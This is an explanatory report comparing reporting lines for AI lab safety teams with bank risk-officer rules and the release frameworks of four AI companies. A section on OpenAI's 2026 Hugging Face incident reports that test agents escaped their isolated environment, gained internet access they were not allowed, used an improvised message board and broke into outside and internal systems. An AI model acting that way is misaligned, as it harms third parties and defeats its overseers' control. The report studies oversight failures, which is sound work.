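# Should AI lab safety teams report to the board rather than to the CEO?

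## What a reporting line controls, and how banks arrange theirs

Companies that train the most capable AI models employ people to judge whether a model is too dangerous to train, use or release. They could report to the chief executive officer (CEO), who also answers for revenue and for keeping pace with competitors, or to the board of directors. People who favor the board argue that a CEO who hears a safety warning just before a launch has a stake in whether the model is judged safe. People who favor the CEO reply that directors work part-time, know the models less well and cannot run a technical team from a boardroom. Banks have had a similar argument about their risk officers for years, and regulators have written rules to address it, so banking is a natural place to look for a precedent.

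A company's board of directors appoints and can dismiss the CEO, and it oversees management. Many directors are non-executive, meaning they do not work at the company day to day. The CEO runs the company and makes any decisions the board has not reserved for itself. A reporting line determines who appoints, pays, directs and dismisses a person, and who receives their findings. Under dual reporting, a team reports to the CEO for its daily work and to the board to protect its independence.

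A reporting line therefore combines authority, access to information, and control of staff and budget, which can easily be separated. It determines who can stop a release and whose objection counts only as advice. It also determines what the board learns, how soon, and whether it hears from the person who found the problem or from the executive who wants to ship. Finally, it determines who hires the safety staff, sets their pay and their share of computing power, and can move or dismiss them. For example, a head of safety might have the right to write to the board every week but no power to delay anything, or a board might have the formal power to stop a release but hear about dangers only from the CEO.

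### A finding one week before launch

In a hypothetical case, a company has a safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards and who decides. The framework requires extra safeguards before release if a model gives a novice substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen. Seven days before a launch, a tester finds that the new model scores above the threshold for those safeguards, but the result isn't clear-cut. The product team thinks the test overstates the danger, and a proper rerun would take two weeks.

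If the safety team reports to the CEO, the tester tells the head of safety, who tells the CEO the same afternoon. The CEO knows the launch plan, can assign engineers to the missing safeguards and can postpone the launch without asking anyone. The CEO can also side with the product team, which probably ends the matter. The directors may learn a month later that the company dealt with a late testing issue, or they may learn nothing. The head of safety can object, but only to the CEO, who sets the safety team's budget for the next year.

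If the head of safety reports to a board committee instead, the finding goes to people who don't have to defend the launch. They have to convene within the week, and perhaps none of them can tell whether the product team is right about the test. Unless the board has reserved the power to halt a release, they must then instruct the CEO to do it, and if the CEO resists, their remaining option is to replace the CEO, which is a drastic step for a two-week delay. Over time, engineers may also show the safety staff less if they come to see them as the directors' inspectors.

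Under dual reporting, the head of safety takes the memo to the CEO that afternoon and copies in the chair of the committee. The CEO decides first, and if the CEO delays the launch, the directors don't need to act. If the CEO goes ahead, the committee knows about the disagreement before the launch, and the CEO cannot dismiss the head of safety without the committee's consent. But the company must still decide who has the power to stop the release, which is the hardest part of the arrangement to settle.

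### Where a safety team fits in the three lines model

Banks and many other large companies divide their risk work using the three lines model. The first line is the people who take and manage risks, such as a bank's lending and trading desks. The second line, headed by the chief risk officer, sets limits, provides expertise and challenges the first. Both lines are part of management. The third line, internal audit, is independent of management and tells the board whether the risk controls work.

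*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI company might adopt the model. The first line is research and product development, where responsibility runs from project leads up to the chief technology or chief scientific officer. The second is a risk management team and the legal and compliance team, under a chief risk officer who reports to both the CEO and the board's risk committee. The third is internal audit, which reports to the board's audit committee. Schuett argues for the third line because non-executive directors depend on information from the executives they oversee, so they need an independent ally inside the company. When Schuett wrote, mid-sized labs such as OpenAI and DeepMind did not usually have a risk management or internal audit team. Big technology companies had both, but those teams paid little attention to AI's risks to society.

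The term "safety team" does not match any single box on this chart. Staff who train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or who build the filters around it, are managing the risks of a product, which is first-line work. Few people would want them to report to the board, any more than a carmaker's brake engineers do. Staff who rule on whether test results put a model over a threshold are doing second-line work, because they are challenging the first line. At an AI company the same researcher may do both in one week, and then rule on whether their own safeguard is good enough. Schuett wrote that technical safety, ethics and policy teams could take on second-line duties, but that they rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management, and that companies should arguably avoid giving them the job. This report's question therefore applies much more to staff who judge models and safeguards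 than to staff who build them.

Schuett collects several criticisms of the model. Second-line staff work close to the people who earn the profits and can absorb their appetite for risk. They may lack the skill to challenge what they review, and they may not realize that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. With several layers of checking, everyone may also assume that somebody else has looked. A new reporting line does little about most of these problems; for example, an officer who answers to the board still depends on engineers for the facts.

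### What the rules for banks require

The main US rule is the Federal Reserve's section 252.33 of title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies*). It covers bank holding companies (firms that own banks) with average assets of $100 billion or more. Each company's board must have a risk committee with no other function. The committee's chair cannot have worked for the company in the previous three years, and at least one member must have experience of managing risk at a large, complex financial firm. The committee meets at least quarterly and reviews regular reports from the chief risk officer, who "must report directly to both the risk committee and chief executive officer". The officer's pay must be consistent with an objective assessment of the company's risks. Section 252.33 does not give the board a say over the officer's appointment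 or removal.

The closest thing in these rules to a model release is the launch of a new product, which the neighboring section on liquidity covers. Liquidity is a bank's ability to pay out cash when customers want it. Senior management approves new products and business lines, and must consider whether a significant new product's liquidity risk stays within the tolerance that the board has set. The board therefore controls launches through a limit fixed in advance.

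Guidelines from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, go further on staff and on disagreement. They cover banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The head of risk sits one level below the CEO and has unrestricted access to the board. The board or its risk committee approves that person's appointment, removal and pay. No executive of a revenue-earning unit may oversee the risk staff. When the risk staff disagree with such a unit over a material risk, they must tell both the CEO and the board. They must also tell the board when they disagree with the CEO or when the CEO is not following the bank's own risk framework. These reports are roughly like the memo in the invented case, except that the head of risk must send them.

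Internal audit has an even firmer reporting line to the board. The board's audit committee approves the audit plan and the chief auditor's appointment, removal and pay, though the CEO may still oversee the auditor's administrative affairs.

European law does more to protect the risk officer's job than to prescribe whom the officer reports to. Article 76 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive of 2013 bars a bank from removing its head of risk without prior approval from the directors who oversee its managers. It also gives the head of risk direct access to those directors where necessary. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards that national regulators then adopt, went further in its *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015). It recommended that the board or its risk committee approve the officer's appointment, dismissal, pay and budget.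 If a bank removes the officer, the Committee said, it should disclose this publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

All of these texts leave the risk officer at least partly under the CEO. Management directs the officer's daily work, while directors receive information and have some control over the officer's employment.

US regulators have started to loosen this regime, but have left the reporting line itself mostly unchanged. The Federal Reserve last amended section 252.33 in 2019, and the dual line was still in force in July 2026. In December 2025, the OCC proposed raising the asset threshold for its guidelines from $50 billion to $700 billion (OCC, 2025). That would cut the number of covered banks from 38 to eight, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight* (2026). The threshold was still $50 billion in August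 2026, and the OCC's list of final rules up to the start of September does not include the change. The Federal Reserve is also revisiting its own size thresholds, according to Roland's *US Fed updating regulatory, supervisory thresholds, Bowman says* (2026).

A change in what examiners look for may matter more. In August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, told their examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, 2026). The new rule also sets a higher standard for formally criticizing a bank (Sanneh, *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*, 2026). A weak or missing risk officer is a governance fault that may not show up in a bank's finances for a year or more, so examiners could find it harder to object in time.

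### Whether the arrangement works

Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risk, although 88 percent of the 415 chief auditors in a 2021 survey in Austria, Germany and Switzerland said that their organizations used it. There is some evidence for internal audit on its own. In a survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of units that auditors had not visited. However, the sample was small, and the survey measured perceptions of risk.

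Two studies of banks deal more directly with the risk officer. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, compared US banks during the 2007–2008 crisis. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board rather than to the CEO had significantly better stock returns and returns on equity. Most of the usual measures of good governance had either no significant relation to performance or a negative one. This study is the closest evidence to a direct test of the question, and it supports reporting to the board.

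Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of the strength and independence of the risk function at US bank holding companies, using measures such as whether the company had a chief risk officer and how that officer's pay compared with the CEO's. Companies that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less exposure to extreme losses during it. From 1995 to 2010, companies with a higher score in one year also tended to have less exposure to extreme losses the next. The index measures the risk function's standing more than its reporting line, so the results are about as consistent with a well-paid, senior risk officer reporting to the CEO as with one reporting to the board.

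Neither study can rule out that caution leads banks both to give the risk officer a strong position and to buy fewer risky assets. If so, the reporting line is a result of caution, and copying it would help less than the correlations suggest. The studies also mostly measure losses to the bank itself, but an AI company's shareholders might make a lot of money from a release that harms other people.

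Silicon Valley Bank's failure is evidence against putting much faith in the organization chart. The bank failed in March 2023, after depositors withdrew some $42 billion in 44 hours, according to Banking Dive. On paper, it had the reporting line that reformers ask for, since its chief risk officer reported directly to the board's risk committee, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023).

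In practice, the bank's risk and audit committees relied "heavily on the Chief Executive Officer" to assess the chief risk officer and the chief auditor, according to a May 2022 letter from Federal Reserve examiners quoted in Treliant's *Silicon Valley Bank Review*. The examiners also faulted the directors for not challenging management on the risk information they received, and internal audit for not holding senior management to account.

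The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, part of its April 2023 review of the failure, describes how the bank came to have no chief risk officer for most of 2022. Examiners and the bank both concluded that the chief risk officer lacked the experience for a bank of that size. In February 2022 the CEO indicated an intent to replace the officer, who left in April. The search for a successor lasted until December, and in the meantime a committee of senior risk officers, many of them new, ran risk management. Supervisors could have cited the bank for violating section 252.33(b), the part of the rule that requires a chief risk officer, but chose not to because the bank was actively looking for one.

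The Federal Reserve's reviewers trace the bank's trouble to a board and management whose abilities had not kept up with its growth. They describe the empty post as the loss of one layer of oversight, so it would be a stretch to say that it sank the bank. Clifford Rossi, a former risk officer at Citigroup, told ThinkAdvisor that his own post there had been open for eight months before he took it in 2007. The CEO does not seem to have been silencing a critic, since supervisors also thought the officer was not up to the job. The risk committee more than doubled its meetings, to 18, according to Banking Dive, but Rossi was struck by how little risk management expertise its members seemed to have. Direct access to directors helps a risk officer much less when the directors cannot judge what the officer tells them.

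### Where the analogy is weak

Government examiners read banks' internal documents, rate their management and can order changes, so a chief risk officer whom the CEO ignores knows that an examiner may ask about it later. The laws on frontier AI are only a year or two old, and no agency yet runs a comparable cycle of examinations and ratings for AI developers. Banks also have established ways to measure risk. A bank's board can set a limit on losses or on reliance on a single source of funding, and checking for a breach is mostly arithmetic, whereas the tester in the invented case has a score that the product team can plausibly dispute. A bank with no risk officer is breaking a specific rule, but most of what an AI company promises about its internal reporting lines is its own policy, which it can rewrite. Schuett adds that findings from other industries may not carry over, because AI companies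 put more weight on research than other firms do and the risks of a general-purpose technology are broader than those of most products.

These differences do not all support the same conclusion. Without an outside examiner backing the safety staff, a reporting line to the board puts less pressure on the CEO than it would at a bank, but it may also be the only check on the CEO. Supervision also did not save Silicon Valley Bank. Examiners had described the weaknesses of its board, risk program and auditors in writing about nine months before the collapse, but EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026) reports that a later independent review found supervisors had failed to address the bank's vulnerabilities.

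## Who can stop a model release at four AI companies

At OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, executives or internal councils decide whether to release a model. Of the four, only OpenAI also gives a board committee written power to halt a release. At the other three, directors could presumably intervene through their general authority over management, but the published safety frameworks don't reserve the decision for them.

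### OpenAI: an advisory group, a chief executive and a board committee

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025, is the company's safety framework. It tracks dangerous capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Before OpenAI deploys a frontier model, staff run automated tests in these areas and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. (The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.)

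The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of staff who review risk findings. The SAG can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a capability threshold, or ask for deeper research. If the model has crossed one, the SAG also reviews a Safeguards Report, which covers how the model could cause severe harm and how well the safeguards work. It can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes.

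The SAG only advises. "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the CEO or someone the CEO designates, accepts any remaining risk and makes the final go/no-go decision. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. It can decide without the SAG's participation, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". In the hypothetical case of a disputed pathogen test a week before launch, the SAG could ask for the two-week rerun, but the CEO could launch anyway.

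The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is the check on OpenAI's CEO, but it was weak at first because the CEO, Sam Altman, was helping to oversee his own release decisions. OpenAI's board formed the SSC in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of the four directors who led it (OpenAI, 2024). Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined that summer while Altman was still a member. In September 2024, OpenAI made the SSC an independent oversight committee, and Altman left it (The Verge, 2024).

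OpenAI could have reversed that change at any time. Doing so became harder in October 2025, when the company restructured and needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. The restructuring left a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a for-profit public benefit corporation that builds and sells the models. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) keeps the SSC as a committee of the nonprofit and requires a contract that gives it "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards, including halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. OpenAI must also tell the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority.

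The power to act below the thresholds matters because a framework covers only the dangers its authors thought to include. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview published by Fortune (2025), that the committee's concerns also include chatbots that harm people's mental health.

The agreement also says that on safety and security issues, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests. This rule is unusual for a company's board, and in principle it answers the complaint that directors care about revenue as much as the CEO does. But it would be hard to enforce, because a director who wants to launch can nearly always argue that delay would hurt the mission, since a less careful competitor might get ahead.

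Most of the directors also sit on both boards, so when the nonprofit's directors oversee the corporation, they are largely overseeing themselves. The chair of the SSC must be a director of the nonprofit only, with the right to observe the corporation's board and committee meetings. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists matching commitments, including that at least two nonprofit directors, counting the chair, would be off the corporation's board within a year. For most of that year, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not sit on the corporation's board.

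The second was Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on model evaluation for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and to the SSC in September 2026, but he has only a non-voting observer's seat at the corporation. In his government role, he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at roughly 15 percent over three years. Given these views, he seems likely to challenge management.

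### How OpenAI's committee has used its power

The best evidence that the SSC has any effect is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay", Kolter said, according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring. He said that the committee's requests for more data had also held up a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

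Kolter's sworn testimony describes a committee that does more than approve every launch. But he was describing his own committee, and the public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long or why. Management could have accepted the delays without pushback because it respects the committee, or because they did the company little harm. Neither delay is known to have gone against a strong wish by the CEO to launch.

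It is also unclear whether a release needs the committee's approval beforehand or the directors can only reverse it afterwards. Under the Preparedness Framework, the SSC gets "visibility into processes" and can review decisions, and the board may reverse them, which leaves the initial decision to the CEO. The state agreement describes an approval right, which suggests that the corporation needs the committee's consent first. An undecided committee would hold up a launch only if its consent were required. The contract that would settle the point isn't public, and Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI hasn't explained what counts as a safety and security decision.

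GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, the higher of its two risk levels, because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch, describes how the company delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its safeguards, then judged them sufficient. But neither that post nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, mentions the SAG or the SSC, so an outsider can't tell from them whether the SSC approved the launch.

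OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. In August 2026, after its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, the company said it would rewrite the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It then rated Astra Critical and released it under the old text. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from training to deployment, but the April 2025 framework still appears to be the latest edition. That edition predates the state agreements and leaves out the committee's power to halt a release.

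OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is a second document, written for legal compliance. The company's lawyers oversee changes to it, and material updates go to the SSC "for oversight". The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees the risks of models in the European Union. However, for details of who decides on a deployment, the document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, under which the CEO decides.

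### Anthropic: an executive who must approve, and a trust that elects directors

Anthropic gives more formal power to a single safety official than OpenAI does. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, staff test a model and report on its capabilities and safeguards. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision. The officer's duties include approving training and deployment decisions, reviewing major contracts for consistency with the policy, and making sure safety work gets enough resources. The officer also proposes policy changes to the board and must notify it of violations that pose a material risk of catastrophe.

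Anthropic's arrangement is a form of dual reporting. The officer's role resembles that of a bank's chief risk officer. A large difference is that Anthropic's officer approves releases, while a risk officer mostly challenges and reports. It is less clear what happens if the CEO and the officer disagree. Requiring both to approve would give the officer a veto, but the policy doesn't protect the officer from dismissal as European law protects a bank's head of risk.

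In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who is also its chief science officer. Kaplan has the standing and technical knowledge that Silicon Valley Bank's risk officer reportedly lacked, and an objection from a co-founder is hard to ignore. But as chief science officer he helps build the models, which is first-line work, while approving them is second-line work. Founders also tend to own a lot of stock.

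Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. These changes can matter as much as any single release decision. Version 2.2, which took effect about a week before the company released Claude Opus 4, narrowed the kinds of insider threat that the required security had to withstand. Anthropic also applied its stricter safeguards at that launch as a precaution, although it had not established that the model needed them. That month therefore offers evidence both for and against leaving the decision with executives.

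Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 dropped the earlier commitment to hold back unilaterally when safeguards weren't ready, and put more weight on published risk reports. The 2025 provisions are therefore better evidence of how Anthropic arranged release decisions in the past than of the exact rules today. An officer's approval is also a weaker check if the policy no longer requires the company to stop.

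Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can influence a model release only indirectly. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove some of the directors. Anthropic designed that share to grow to a majority of the board. The company must also notify the trustees of certain major actions, but they can't order it to delay a model. If they object to a release, they would have to change the directors, who could then instruct or replace the CEO. That is a slow way to respond to a test result. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

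The trust might still have more influence over the years than a committee that reviews launches. Directors appointed by people with no stake in the company may choose a different CEO or approve a stricter policy. Outsiders would find this influence hard to judge, because little of it would show up in a record of halted releases.

### Google DeepMind: internal councils inside a large company

Google DeepMind is part of Google, whose parent company is Alphabet, so Alphabet's board is several levels above the people who test models. Two councils handle most of the safety oversight. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles. Google DeepMind named its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, as one of the council's two chairs in an April 2025 post on its approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The AGI Safety Council,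 led by co-founder Shane Legg, focuses on extreme risks from more powerful systems.

Under the February 2025 version of the company's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a critical capability level needs a safety case, a written argument that its risks are acceptable. The model can go into general release only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" finds the case adequate. The framework gives the two councils and Google's Trust and Compliance Council as examples of such bodies. A council can therefore block general release by withholding its approval, but executives and employees run the councils, so the decision stays inside management.

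At Alphabet, their findings would most naturally go to the board's Audit and Compliance Committee, which oversees the company's major risks. The framework gives the committee no role in release decisions. In 2024 the investor Trillium Asset Management proposed adding AI oversight to the committee's charter, but Alphabet's board opposed the proposal and it failed. The committee could still hear about AI risks without that change, but because it also handles accounts, privacy and antitrust cases, it would probably get only summaries, long after the council had decided.

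### Microsoft: executive officers, and a joint board that one member bypassed

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, from February 2025, also leaves the decision with executives. Staff assess a model's dangerous capabilities before and after safeguards, then send the results and a recommendation to the executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, who decide. The Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee of Microsoft's board oversees the company's responsible AI policies, a more explicit assignment than at Alphabet, but the framework doesn't send individual releases to the committee.

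Microsoft and OpenAI also set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, with members from both companies, to approve the release of models above a certain capability. In principle, neither CEO controls this check. But in June 2024, Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, alleged that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022 without the joint board's approval. Microsoft first denied using the model there, then acknowledged that it had.

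The incident shows that an approval requirement does little when the company that needs approval already has the model and can deploy it. The joint board could object only if somebody told it about the test. It is unclear whether the board still operates, and neither of OpenAI's current frameworks gives it a role in release decisions.

| Company and main documents | Who assesses and advises | Who decides | Who can overrule |
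|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (framework of April 2025, state agreements of October 2025) | Safety staff, then the SAG | CEO or a delegate | SSC, which can halt a release; the board, which can reverse a decision |
| Anthropic (policy of May 2025, since rewritten) | Evaluation staff | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, through its general authority; the trust only by changing directors |
| Google DeepMind (framework of February 2025) | Safety researchers | Internal councils | Senior management; Alphabet's board, through its general authority |
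| Microsoft (framework of February 2025) | Staff who evaluate models | Executive officers or delegates | Microsoft's board, through its general authority |

### What makes a safety board more than advisory

Published frameworks across the wider industry look much the same. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored above 25 percent on the criterion of a board risk committee. These scores rate documents, so a company would score well for describing in detail a committee it ignores, and badly if its framework left out an active one.

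*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) offers a better way to judge such a body, based on five design choices: responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making and resources. Decision-making includes whether the body's decisions bind the company, and most safety bodies fall short there. The SAG has detailed responsibilities and expert members, but the CEO can overrule it. Google's external AI ethics council, announced in March 2019 as a source of advice, was weaker still. The company dissolved it in early April after employees objected to one of its members.

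Legal structure determines how easily a company can take back a safety body's power to stop a release. The power of OpenAI's SSC is the best protected, because it rests partly on an agreement with a state, and disputes over that agreement go to a California court. Google DeepMind's management could presumably reorganize its councils without outside approval. The Deployment Safety Board had no obvious way to make either of the two companies its members came from comply, although the mixed membership made it look independent.

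Choosing the reviewers involves a harder trade-off. Kaplan and Legg know the technology and hear about problems early, but they have a stake in the models they review. Kolter and Christiano have more distance from the business and unusual expertise for directors. Their expertise reduces the risk that the committee can't judge what it hears, a danger illustrated by Silicon Valley Bank. Few boards could recruit two people like them, so OpenAI's arrangement may be difficult to copy.

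The SSC looks weakest on resources. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the corporation. The committee's right of approval is a much weaker check if it has to rely on the company's own account of what it is approving.

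## How risk information reaches the board, and what the law requires

A board can act only on what it knows, and directors get most of their information about a company from the executives they supervise. In 2023 OpenAI's board could dismiss the CEO without investors' approval, but two of its former members say it couldn't find out whether the company's safety processes worked.

### What OpenAI's directors did not know in 2023

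On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed CEO Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, were two of the four directors who made the decision. In May 2024 they wrote in The Economist that senior leaders at the company had privately brought them grave concerns about Altman, and that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

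Toner gave examples that month on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said the directors learned from Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" to know how well those processes worked. Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), describes how OpenAI's independent directors heard about the GPT-4 test in India that bypassed the joint board with Microsoft. An employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting.

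Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, replied in The Economist that they did not accept these claims. They wrote that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months, and that they had found Altman highly forthcoming in their own dealings with him. They also cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI summarized in March 2024. The firm concluded that the previous board had dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that his conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

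The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Toner mostly complained that directors couldn't rely on what the CEO told them, which is a breakdown of trust that can occur even when no product is dangerous. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't check how the firm weighed the specific examples.

In an October 2025 deposition in *Musk v. Altman*, Ilya Sutskever said that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman at the independent directors' request, while he was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director himself. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever acknowledged that he had relied on secondhand accounts. The directors were therefore depending on two executives who were unhappy with their boss, and they had no staff of their own to check the memo.

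The directors had the formal power to dismiss Altman, but he returned within five days, after more than 700 of some 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Toner and McCauley left the board. Better information might have helped the directors explain their decision and perhaps kept some of the staff on their side. But employees also had a lot of money at stake in a planned share sale, and a memo would not have changed that. A board is more likely to be obeyed if it can order a two-week delay than if it can only dismiss the CEO.

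### What the safety committee knew in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents for hacking ability when they escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents also compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents had gained internet access they weren't supposed to have. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what these warnings meant, and the tests resumed. Not For Private Gain adds that responders linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required".

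The critics at Not For Private Gain could find no public information on whether the SSC heard any of this before the break-in, and they asked OpenAI to disclose how and when it informed the committee. The nonprofit has hired people for grantmaking but apparently none to support the committee, even though OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware require the corporation to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, at no cost. In *Musk v. Altman*, Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". This suggests that he doesn't think of the nonprofit as having safety staff, but he was answering a question about safety research, so it isn't an admission that nobody supports the committee.

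OpenAI's public account of the SSC's role covers the period after the break-in. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the SSC would oversee the review and that management was regularly briefing the committee on new controls. It later said it would take the results to the SSC and the SAG. The company does not appear to have said whether the committee knew about the May sighting or the June advice. In August, OpenAI admitted weaknesses in how it escalated early signs, and promised clearer rules on when staff must raise a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In describing these rules, OpenAI did not say when the SSC must be told.

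This incident suggests that a new reporting line might not fix the problem. The May sighting apparently didn't reach the people leading the July response, let alone the CEO, so a head of safety who answered to the board might have had nothing to pass on. A rule that every containment failure must be reported to the committee would have helped more, because it wouldn't depend on someone first recognizing that the failure was important. Even then, directors without staff might have read a report about a message board and not followed up.

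### Letting employees go around management

One remedy is to let employees take concerns to directors without going through their managers. In June 2024, 11 current or former OpenAI employees and two current or former Google DeepMind employees signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI.

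The letter asked companies to accept four principles:

- They would not use agreements, or threats to employees' vested pay, to stop criticism about risks.
- They would create a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organization.
- They would support a culture of open criticism, as long as employees protected trade secrets.
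- They would not retaliate against employees who went public with confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

Only the second principle bears directly on reporting lines. It would let an employee contact directors directly, whoever the safety team reports to.

Companies adopted parts of the four principles. OpenAI had already released most former employees from non-disparagement agreements in May 2024, after Vox reported that people who refused to sign could lose vested equity. It also said it had an anonymous hotline, and later published its policy on raising concerns. Anthropic's 2025 scaling policy let staff report violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, with a route to directors if the complaint was about that officer. The policy also ruled out non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. No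 leading developer appears to have adopted all four principles. The last is the hardest for a company to accept because it would leave employees to judge when the internal channels had failed.

An anonymous channel is easy to set up, and with one, OpenAI's directors would not have had to rely on a chance meeting in a hallway. But it works only if somebody recognizes a problem and trusts the channel. Safety teams are small, so a detailed complaint can easily identify its author. A director who receives a complaint also has to find out whether it is true, usually by asking management. Some employees would rather sign their names. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote openly to the SSC and two other bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* in October 2026, after OpenAI had dismissed them.

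### Internal audit

Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that an internal audit team could identify risk practices that don't work and give directors a more accurate picture of the company's risks. The team could also be a contact point for whistleblowers, with the access to investigate what they report.

In the hypothetical case of the disputed pathogen test, internal auditors might have asked about six months before launch what the company does when a score is unclear, and told the board if nobody had an answer. They wouldn't rule on the score itself a week before launch, because they don't normally decide whether a model is safe. So a company can have internal audit report to the board without changing who the safety team reports to.

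Schuett names three limits: audits add friction, senior management can capture the auditors, and the benefits depend on whether the individual auditors can spot a bad practice. Capture is the most serious for a board that wants an independent source. At Silicon Valley Bank, the chief auditor had a reporting line to the directors, but they relied on the CEO to judge the auditor's performance. Lack of skill is also a problem, since the OpenAI staff who first saw the message board knew far more about AI agents than most auditors do, and the warning still got lost.

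The first design choice in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) is what to audit. Auditors can examine the model itself, for example by checking whether tests of dangerous capabilities measure what they are meant to. They can also examine the systems around it, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response, or governance, including who can block a release and whether safety committees function. Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they cost the most, delay releases and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around safeguards. Audits of systems and governance need less specialized knowledge and stay valid for longer.

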